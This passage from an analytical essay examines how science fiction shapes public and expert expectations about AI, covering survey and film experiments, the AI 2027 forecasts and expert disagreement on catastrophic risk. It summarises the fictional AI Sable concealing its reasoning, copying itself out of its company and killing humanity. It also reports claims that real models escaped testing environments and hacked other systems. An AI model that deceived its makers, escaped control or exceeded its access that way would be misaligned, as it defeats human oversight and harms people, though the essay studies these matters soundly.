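The authors have changed their minds about the dates more than once. By late 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030". Their organisation, the AI Futures Project (2026), then moved its forecast much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a great deal. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given such AI only a 50%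 chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

A reader who took the title as a prediction would have thought it was failing in 2025 and coming true in late 2026, even though the story had not changed. The forecasts shifted because of evidence about real AI, and readers should look at that evidence. The story's dates and quantities are an advantage because they let people notice when events depart from it.

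### Sable, and whether a story can be an argument

In the story in the middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which does much of its thinking in a form that people cannot read. While working on mathematics problems, Sable concludes that it could better achieve its goals if its makers could not change it. It hides this from them, copies itself out of the company, and acquires money and human helpers. Later it releases a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors depend more and more on AI to do their work, and eventually everyone dies.

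Yudkowsky and Soares consider the plot about Sable very improbable, but they think its ending is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where a spectator can predict who will win but not the moves.

Those two claims are consistent if nearly every path leads to the same ending, but the story can't show that because it follows only one path. It can answer a person who says she cannot imagine how software could hurt anyone. Persuading her that extinction is likely requires the arguments in the rest of the book.

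Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is also mostly stories. In the chapter that sets out its main argument, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about another imaginary AI, but almost no research on real ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI strange goals that its makers did not intend. Barnett and colleagues reply that people use AI millions of times a day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill anyone. They argue that no behaviour could count against a theory that treats friendly behaviour as a possible disguise, and compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office.

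Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's claim that people will get only one chance to make superintelligence safe. Engineers made cars and planes safer by fixing problems as they appeared, and AI companies have done the same with chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered that it wouldn't matter whether hostile dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because once grown they would roast their owners. They reply that nobody knows how dragons grow up, because dragons don't exist. This objection is fair, because the analogy illustrates the claim that slow growth wouldn't help without supporting it.

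The critics founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have an interest in the answer. They open their essay by saying that their own critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. Their interest doesn't make their complaint wrong, but a novice using Goldman's tests would want to know about it.

When someone reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that some dangers would not appear until AI was very capable, so a lack of evidence from weaker systems proves little. The reader added that when researchers do produce bad behaviour in a test, people dismiss the test as artificial. Another reader thought the danger didn't depend on strange goals, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish goals would be dangerous too.

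The first reply is right that people can reason about things that haven't happened yet, as Asimov did with Speedy in "Runaround". But readers can check each step of that story because Asimov gives them all the rules. Sable's behaviour depends on how training shapes a real AI, which readers can't check by thinking about the story. Researchers can test some of the steps in Sable's story, though, such as whether models hide their reasoning, behave differently when they think nobody is watching, or try to avoid being changed. A lay person who finishes the story worried could reasonably ask what those tests have found.

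### A president asks about *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games connects by telephone to a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the film's effect on policy in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983. A few days later, in a meeting about nuclear missiles, he described the plot to officials and members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen.

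Vessey looked into it and told Reagan a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy for protecting government computers and communications.

The directive doesn't mention the film, so the link between them depends on Kaplan's account. The worry also predated the film. The directive replaced a 1977 policy on protecting communications, and Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had been warning about the security of shared computers since 1967. Ware was one of the experts the film's writers consulted. They asked him whether an outsider could really get into a military computer. He said it was possible, because some officers liked to work from home and left a way in. Ware's warning therefore took sixteen years to reach the president, and it reached him through the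 film.

Reagan asked someone who could find out about real computers, rather than treating the plot of *WarGames* as evidence. But the film didn't help with the question of whom to trust to protect those computers. The directive that followed gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a leading part in protecting computers outside the military. Many in Congress objected to giving a spy agency that much power at home, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 Congress gave responsibility for most civilian government computers to a civilian agency.

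## What studies find about science fiction and expectations

Critics and defenders of science fiction both assume that stories change what people expect. Bostrom's good-story bias exists only if films make robot wars seem more likely than they are, and Robinson's case for the genre depends on novels preparing readers for strange futures. Psychologists, political scientists and media researchers have tested this assumption, though mostly on related subjects such as household robots, autonomous weapons and political rebellion.

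Studies of how science fiction affects expectations seem to contradict each other, partly because they measured different things. A film could make someone more afraid of AI, change whether she supports it, convince her that it is coming, or just make it easier to picture. Any of these can happen without the others. Someone may describe a robot uprising in detail and still think it will never happen, or be sure that superintelligence is coming and look forward to it.

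### A lifetime of viewing or one gripping story

Cultivation theory holds that repeated exposure to a medium or genre slowly shapes what people believe about the world, even if no single work persuades them. George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of television as a whole. If television usually shows scientists as good people whose work proves dangerous, for example, heavy viewers may come to like scientists but worry about science. Later researchers applied the theory to particular genres, and *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) extends it to what the public thinks about AI that is as capable as people, covering both science fiction and news.

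Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that people in this state dispute the story less, so they are more likely to accept what it implies. On this theory, a single story may be enough to change what someone believes.

Cultivation theory predicts that science fiction will have more effect on a man who has it on every evening while he cooks than on a woman who sees one such film a year and can't stop thinking about it. Transportation theory predicts the opposite. But the theories can also be combined. If frequent viewers tend to be more absorbed, years of viewing may change their minds through that absorption.

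In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered an online survey about how often they watched science fiction and how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt when they did. They then gave their views on mind uploading and terraforming, two technologies that do not exist yet. Mind uploading means copying a human mind into a computer, which is close to Kurzweil's idea of people merging with AI. Terraforming means changing other planets so that people can live on them.

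The table shows how much higher people scored for each step up a four-step viewing scale, after adjusting for age, income, politics and other differences. It also shows how much of that link absorption accounted for.

| Opinion | Overall link with viewing | Part that ran through absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Support for mind uploading (0 to 4) | 0.31 | not significant |
| Support for terraforming (0 to 4) | 0.16 | 0.15 |
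| Belief that mind uploading is likely (0 to 3) | not significant | 0.06 |
| Belief that terraforming is likely (0 to 3) | 0.08 | 0.11 |

People who watched science fiction nearly every day scored almost a point higher on support for mind uploading than people who rarely watched it, and absorption explained little of the difference. For terraforming, absorption explained nearly all of the link between watching science fiction and support. Cultivation theory therefore fits the mind uploading result, while the theory based on absorption fits the terraforming result. Total hours of television and film made no clear difference to any of the four opinions, so if cultivation was at work, it depended on watching science fiction in particular.

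Science fiction viewing was linked more weakly to expectations than to support. Frequent viewers were not reliably more likely to expect anyone to develop mind uploading. People who followed science and technology news closely were more likely to expect both technologies, and that link was stronger than any between science fiction and expectations.

However, the survey did not compare the theories fairly, because it recorded everyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month as not absorbed at all. Someone who watches one film a year and can't stop thinking about it would have counted as not absorbed, even though people like this could show that absorption matters more than quantity.

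Fans support mind uploading even though science fiction often makes it look horrible. In one episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, two dead lovers reunite in a simulated world, but in another a man keeps uploaded minds as slaves. David Kirby, who studies science in film, argues that even a frightening story can create excitement about a technology by showing it at work. His example is *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film that generated enthusiasm for virtual reality. Critics therefore can't infer how audiences feel about robots by counting the hostile ones in films.

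### Fans may have been different from the start

Surveys like this one cannot show that films changed anyone's mind. People who already like the idea of uploading their minds may choose to watch films about it. An interest in technology could also lead people both to watch the films and to support mind uploading.

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen. They recruited almost half at a screening of *Blade Runner* in London and the rest online. The more films people had seen, the more positive they were about robots, whether the robots in the films were friendly or hostile. The number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Three films with likeable robots, including *Wall-E*, had a small link of their own with positive attitudes, while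 *The Terminator* and *2001* had no significant link with attitudes. But as Riek and colleagues pointed out, people who enjoy these films are probably already interested in technology.

Betsch, Sprengholz and Sunstein (2021), in *Health, Technology, and Genre Preferences*, found that science fiction fans trusted science more than other people did and were more willing to go along with efforts to limit the spread of COVID-19. They may have learned from the genre that science solves problems, or people who trust science may enjoy stories about it.

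Some invented figures show how large a gap can appear when films have no effect at all:

| Group | People | Watch a lot of science fiction | Support AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology enthusiasts | 500 | 60% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 500 | 20% | 40% |

Suppose that frequent viewers and other people are equally likely to support AI, both among enthusiasts and among non-enthusiasts. There are 400 frequent viewers, of whom 300 are enthusiasts and 280 (70%) support AI. Of the other 600 people, 320 (53%) support it. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would show a gap of 17 percentage points, although no film had changed anyone's opinion. Comparing enthusiasts only with other enthusiasts would remove the gap, but researchers can do this only for differences they measured.

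In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a survey that questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Frequent viewers of science fiction became neither more nor less supportive of AI than others who started with the same views. People who followed technology news became somewhat more supportive.

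Six months is a short time to test a theory about slow change. Most of these people had been watching films for decades, so any effect may have been complete before the first interview.

Brewer and colleagues also found that the link between science fiction and support for AI depended on what else people did. These are the levels of support their model predicted for the second interview, on a scale from 0 to 4:

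| Other habits | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who followed the news became more favourable to AI, while fans who talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues became much less favourable. Brewer and colleagues had predicted only the first pattern. In a sample of news stories from those months, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as something that could get out of control, so the news may have made the genre's friendly robots seem more realistic than its killer robots. To explain the second pattern, the researchers suggested afterwards that people may find menacing robots more interesting to talk about.

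Both patterns could be real, and they would have opposite effects on a fan who reads the news and also talks about it. But adding these combinations to the model raised the share of variation it explained in people's later attitudes only from 48.5% to 49.3%. Most of the explained variation came from the attitudes people already held in March and from differences such as gender and party.

### Killer robots

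Some campaigners want to ban "killer robots", their name for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results in Good Authority.

They varied how the survey described the weapons, to see whether the phrase "killer robots" increased opposition. They also asked people which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on the weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, which psychologists call "priming". The other half answered it afterwards.

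Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and the gap was wider among those who had answered the film questions first. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the label made no difference, and concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening.

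The wider gap is better evidence of the films' influence than the link between viewing and opposition, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions, while heavy viewers may differ from other people in many ways. If thinking about films made fans more hostile to the weapons, the films were probably part of their reasoning. But the effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers, and a result found in one part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke than one found in all of it. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical reasons.

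This study can be reconciled with the one by Riek and colleagues, in which people who had seen more robot films liked robots more, because a person can want a robot to clean the house and not want one to decide whom to shoot. *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, by Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues, reports similarly mixed attitudes in a national survey about editing human genes. People who paid more attention to science fiction saw both more risk and more benefit in the technology. Researchers who asked only about risk or only about benefit would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the genre makes people fearful.

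The gene-editing survey also found that conservatives and liberals who paid close attention to science fiction differed less in how concerned they were than other conservatives and liberals did. If the same were true of AI, shared stories might slightly weaken the partisan divide that some safety campaigners fear. But as with the other surveys, science fiction fans from different parties may have had more in common to begin with.

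### Experiments with films

The best way to find out whether a film changes people is to choose at random who watches it. Viewers and non-viewers should then be alike on average in everything except whether they saw the film.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students one of two films. About half watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which a retired jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The others watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who investigate a man building a time machine. The students answered questions about robots that care for the elderly after the film and again about two weeks later.

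Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do. They scored one point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference had hardly shrunk two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one, with an estimated difference of 0.16 points. The margin of error was about half a point either way, so the film could have made students noticeably more willing or somewhat less.

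Appel and colleagues nevertheless reported an indirect effect on willingness, which they calculated in three steps:

1. The robot film raised the clarity of students' ideas by 1.00 point.
2. Each extra point of clarity went with a rise of 0.38 in how well students felt such robots fitted their own lives and principles.
3. Each extra point on that measure went with a rise of 0.79 in willingness to use one.

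Multiplying the three gives 0.30. Only the first step comes from the random choice of film. The other two compare students whose clarity or attitude differed for reasons the researchers did not control, so they show only correlation. Some students may have had a clear idea of care robots because they already liked them. If the indirect effect is real, the small overall effect suggests that something else about the film may have put students off. Appel and colleagues thought that understanding a new technology better might also make it less appealing.

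The experiment gives little support to transportation theory. Both films absorbed students equally, as a fair comparison requires, but students who felt more absorbed did not respond more strongly to the robot. The robot in the film was friendly, and Appel and colleagues accepted that a story about dangerous technology might have a different effect.

A futuristic setting may make people more careful about what they take from a story. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment by David Rapp and others in which readers used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than readers who had found the same kind of information in an ordinary story.

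Political fiction has produced clearer changes of attitude. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments on dystopian stories with 272 adults recruited online and about 700 college students. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, in which young people rebel against a cruel government. One group was given a similar series, *Divergent*, instead. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how justified violent protest and armed rebellion are against an unjust government.

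The table shows how many points higher the dystopian group scored than the group it was compared with:

| Comparison | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: *Hunger Games* and no story | 8 | 8 |
| Experiment 1: *Divergent* and no story | 6 | 10 |
| Experiment 2: *Hunger Games* and no story | 7 | 9 |
| Experiment 3: *Hunger Games* and no story | 5 (not significant) | 5 (not significant) |
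| Experiment 3: *Hunger Games* and news of real protests | 7 | 6 (borderline) |

People who watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films were no more willing to justify rebellion, so violence on screen did not explain the change. In the third experiment, news reports of protesters in Thailand facing tear gas and water cannons also had little effect, so the fictional rebellion seems to have influenced people more than the real one.

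The third experiment is weaker than the other two, because the dystopian group did not differ significantly from people who had seen nothing. Jones and Paris also used a lenient test, which looks only for changes in the direction they had predicted. Still, all ten differences were in the same direction. When Jones and Paris combined the experiments, support for armed rebellion was 27 out of 100 among people who had seen *The Hunger Games* and 20 among those who had not.

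In the same experiments, people who knew *The Hunger Games* before taking part were also more willing to justify violence, by about 6 points after adjusting for age and sex. They may have learned this from the books, or rebellious people may like the books. Surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the random assignment in the experiments shows that the story itself can have an effect.

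Dystopian fiction did not lower participants' trust in politicians, although commentators often worry that it makes audiences cynical. In Good Authority, Jones and Paris added that a dark story alone is very unlikely to lead people to protest, since protest also requires grievances, resources and opportunity.

The villains in these stories are human rulers, so the results apply to AI only by analogy. The results also concern what people think is right and give little evidence about what they expect to happen. If stories about AI work in the same way, they might affect how drastic a response to AI people would accept more than how large they think the risk is.

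Other experiments have measured outcomes even less related to forecasting. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* describes two with nearly 1,000 participants. In one, some participants read about people fleeing an asteroid, some read a realistic version with a wildfire, and some read nothing. The researchers wanted to know whether science fiction makes people feel awe, and whether that awe makes them feel a bond with all humanity. Such a bond might affect how much risk someone would accept for eight billion people, but it would not help them estimate the risk.

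Brewer and colleagues summarise an experiment on attitudes to AI. Participants saw either menacing images, such as Skynet, or pictures of helpful robots, along with a text that presented AI as progress or as a danger. Support was highest among those who saw helpful robots with the hopeful text, and lowest among those who saw menacing images with the alarming text. Film images may therefore strengthen a message that matches them, which matters to campaigners choosing images.

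An experiment can show that a film caused a change, but it tests only a few minutes or hours of viewing. Cultivation theory is about the effects of years of viewing. Surveys can cover that longer period, but they cannot show cause as clearly, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow up watching science fiction.

### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied how easily people can picture the future at all. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology or worked in computing. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 in 2024 and 2025. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

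The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and then a very good one, without worrying about how likely either was. They asked separately what the student actually expected, which let them distinguish what students imagined from what they believed.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it too. Some knew the plots only from jokes and conversation. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." When an interviewer asked another to describe a bad future, she answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a title as shorthand this way and assumed the interviewer would understand.

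The students described good futures in much less detail than bad ones. They hoped AI would cure diseases and take over dangerous jobs, but few could describe a society in which this had happened. Many pictured the present with added conveniences, such as smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Only a few could name a film that showed an attractive future. More than half said the bad future was easier to imagine, and some who said the opposite seemed to be trying to stay optimistic.

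Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap". They think that films give people ready-made plots for disaster, with characters and turning points, but almost none for success. A voter with this gap can say what she wants to prevent but may struggle to say what she wants AI companies to build. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and works backwards to the steps that could lead there.

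The interviews cannot show that films caused the gap. Disasters may be easier to imagine regardless of what people watch, because a single failure can cause one, while a good society needs many things to go right. One student thought happy futures offer less drama, which would explain both the films and the gap. A better test would be to give some people a detailed story about a good future and see whether they could then invent others.

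The students could picture a disaster without expecting one. Six of the 60 called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most of the others thought it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Several explained that a film needs conflict to attract an audience, so they knew about the bias that worried Bostrom and corrected for it.

The students may even have overcorrected for the films. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so unfair to it. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. In the interviews, students who thought something like the films might come true usually placed it 100 to 200 years away, long after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. That could lead them to dismiss the danger, since someone who expects it in the 22nd century has little reason to care about it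 at the next election.

The interview asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged such late dates. But the students put the worst outcomes even later and described good futures as close to the present. Their hopes and fears were therefore about different periods, and perhaps different kinds of AI.

Making a distant risk feel closer may not be enough to change what people want done about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments in which AI helped people imagine how a policy risk could affect their own lives. The risks felt closer afterwards, but attitudes changed less consistently. For the same increase in closeness, attitudes changed about 1.5 times as much for satellites as for science funding. This may be because science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, so people already had firmer opinions about it. If so, opinions about AI risk may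 have been easier to change before millions of people started arguing about extinction in the autumn of 2026.

The students in the second group of interviews relied less on fiction. In 2021, many had never used anything more advanced than Siri, so films were almost their only source. By 2024, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Earlier students often assumed that AI could not make real art, while later ones worried that it already was. Some of the later students found the films more believable because a machine could already hold a conversation, but others thought that using one showed how exaggerated the films were.

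These were different students, so the interviews do not show anyone changing their mind. Sixty young people at universities in one city also cannot represent the public, and older people may have seen less dystopian fiction or used AI less. The last interviews took place in February 2025, and AI has become far more capable since then.

Respondents to the American survey from March 2020 gave the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Brewer and colleagues report that about 11% mentioned science fiction, compared with 83% of the Hungarian students. Nearly half of the Americans gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers". Much of the difference must come from the method, since the survey respondents had one box to type in, while the students were interviewed for at least half an hour and invited to imagine disasters. Films come up quickly when someone asks what could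 go wrong, though they may not be most people's first thought about AI.

### How little of this is about the Singularity

We can't tell from these results whether science fiction makes people expect an intelligence explosion, or changes when they expect it. The closest result concerns mind uploading, one technology from the version of the Singularity in which people merge with machines. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of it but not reliably more likely to think it would happen. In the 2020 survey, about 3% of the Americans (56 of 1,936) answered that AI might take over or end the world. Science fiction viewing did not predict whether people thought of AI as a danger in general.

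Researchers could test the question more directly by randomly assigning people to watch *The Terminator*, a film about a quieter loss of control, or a comedy. They could then ask everyone how likely it is that people will lose control of AI, and by what year, and ask again six months later. They could also ask viewers of *The Terminator* why the machine attacked, to find out what they remember. If viewers answered that it hated humanity, the film's critics would be right to worry, even though the film gives a different reason.

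Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose letting people experience simulated future technologies so that researchers can record what they do as well as what they say. They acknowledge serious doubts about the validity of such experiments and consider limits on which technologies the method should cover. The Singularity would be especially hard to study this way, because nobody could faithfully simulate life among greater minds if Vinge was right that nobody can foresee it.

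Even the simpler experiment would have trouble finding people unfamiliar with the films. The Hungarian student who had never seen *The Terminator* still knew the plot and thought it had influenced him. With participants like him, researchers could measure how one more film changes expectations, but not what people would expect from AI if nobody had ever made films about it.

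## How far experts agree, and how public expectations compare

Judging whether films have distorted the public's picture of AI requires a more accurate picture to compare it with. Expert opinion is the obvious candidate, and a lay person who followed Huemer's advice to defer to experts would adopt it. But there may be no expert view to adopt. That depends on how far experts agree, how well they know the subject, what they stand to gain and how accurate their predictions have been.

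### Agreement about concern, disagreement about size

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. For six of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

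| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
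| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Although 77% of the respondents agreed with the statement in the first row, 43% thought that catastrophic risks were overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible. A doctor, for example, can think that the newspapers exaggerate a disease and still want her colleagues to watch for it. A lay person therefore learns little from the 77% about how big the risk is.

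Field found that the answers tended to form two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" expected it to have no goals of its own, thought people could switch it off, and wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to try to preserve itself and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. So the experts' disagreement about the risk comes partly from disagreeing, as Boudry and Bostrom do, about what kind of thing advanced AI will be. The clusters are loose, though. Field counted two answers as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

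The survey also has a serious sampling problem, because only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. If researchers who worry about catastrophe were twice as likely to reply as those who don't, the true share who think researchers should be concerned would be 63%, rather than the reported 77%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 53%. If instead the unworried were twice as likely to reply, it would be 87%.

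The column for safety researchers deserves even less weight. Every average in it is a multiple of one seventh, so it probably describes seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the survey. Goldman would therefore expect them to agree, because they learned from the same teachers.

A much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts covered thousands of researchers who had published AI papers. According to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. The most outspoken experts are further apart. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero.

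Experts therefore offer a lay person no consensus on the size of the risk, and Hardwig would tell her to suspend belief about it. But if about 40% of the people who publish AI research put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, she can't dismiss the risk as something only filmgoers take seriously. A 10% chance is a million times the limit Price borrowed from aviation, so experts would have to disagree far less before their disagreement stopped mattering to a government.

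### Two kinds of competence

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence. This is the idea, which skluug found in the plot of *The Terminator*, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on.

The abstract of Field's paper reports that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. A table later in the paper lists 63% as unfamiliar with it. The two figures leave 16% unaccounted for, because they come from different parts of a five-point scale:

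| Answer | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| "Never heard of it" or "Heard of it" | 63% |
| "Know a little" | about 16% |
| "Know a fair amount" or "Know it well" | 21% |

The 21% figure covers only experts who knew the concept fairly well or better. At least 37% had heard of it, and more had if anyone chose "Heard of it", which Field counted as unfamiliar. The abstract therefore understates how many experts had heard of the concept. Some probably also knew the idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation.

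Still, many people who build AI were barely familiar with the main arguments about its dangers. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want. Safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about the harder parts of machine learning. Whether AI could escape control is a "hybridized" question in Ballantyne's sense, and Field's results suggest that few respondents had mastered both kinds of knowledge it requires.

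The experts who knew least about safety were also the least worried. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. If so, a novice should give more weight to the worried experts, who know the arguments and find them convincing.

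But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, just as people who like technology are more likely to watch films about robots. The link is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for about 5% of the variation in whether experts thought the risks were overstated.

Field did run a more direct test. Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One text, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, explained the fear that AI's goals might not match ours. Another was a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a third was an older warning about several technologies, and the last was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. The experts liked Russell's text best, but none of the four clearly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation,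 because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes of reading may not make up for years of unfamiliarity.

### Who gains from which answer

In Field's survey, people in industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and safety researchers were by far the least likely. The groups' answers mostly suited their work, so either group may be biased, but beliefs also affect which jobs people take. An engineer who thought her product might kill everyone would find it hard to keep building it, and someone who thought the danger imaginary would be unlikely to make a career of preventing it. Industry respondents also disagreed more strongly than safety researchers with the complaint that safety work wastes time, which self-interest alone doesn't easily explain. However, there seem to have been only 14 industry respondents.

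The warnings from company leaders are harder to interpret. In September 2026, Amodei called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. People usually believe someone who criticises his own product, because he has something to lose, but critics such as Philip Ball think that talk of extinction helps to sell the product by making it sound powerful.

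Goldman's method shows how much a novice's confidence should depend on which of these views is right. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a chief executive would issue such a warning if the danger were real, and a 20% chance that he would if it weren't. A novice who started at even odds should then be 75% confident that the danger is real. If the warning is good for business, and the chance that he would issue it without a real danger is 50% instead, she should be only about 55% confident. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies can measure the real ones. She would do better to find experts who gain nothing either way.

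Most Americans seem to distrust AI executives without dismissing warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll from the same month in which only 26% thought the extinction warnings were a marketing stunt. The Quinnipiac poll also found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Many people apparently want AI to be checked by experts who are independent of the companies.

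### Forecasts that moved by decades

Experts' forecasts of when AI will match people are easier to check than their forecasts of extinction. Field cites two older surveys in which AI experts' median dates for human-level AI were 2061 and 2060. By late 2026, some of the most prominent people in AI expected it within about three years.

In November, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a provisional estimate of 65% that what he calls "minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expected AGI within two to three years. That autumn, the AI Futures Project also moved its forecast much earlier.

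None of this strictly refutes the older surveys. At the start of 2020, an expert might have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years and assumed the same chance each year until it arrived. That implies about a 13% chance of arrival before 2028. Its arrival by then would surprise her, but events with a 13% chance happen often. She and Legg may also be predicting different things, because definitions of AGI vary and Field notes that the answers are sensitive to them.

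The direction of the revisions is more revealing than their size, because good forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now. If experts keep being surprised by how fast AI improves, their forecasts have been too cautious. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved later and then earlier again, so they don't show this bias, though they aren't very precise.

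Kurzweil's forecast now looks more accurate than those of most professionals twenty years ago. He predicted that a machine could pass for human in conversation by 2029, which is close to when Hassabis expects AGI. One forecast is weak evidence of skill, though, because someone was likely to name a date near the right one by chance.

The 35% of experts who told Field that people can "always" just turn off a misbehaving AI were assuming that someone would notice in time. Evidence on this is starting to appear. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) refers to recent revelations that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their secure testing environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Their makers may have been able to shut them down afterwards, but the break-ins had already happened.

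Predicting the date correctly wouldn't settle what happens next. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this would end in superintelligence, and they think the pace at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects the world. Even if Legg is right about 2028, they could still be right about 2035. An expert who has predicted AI's abilities well has shown foresight about engineering, which is a different subject from how societies respond.

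### What Americans say they fear

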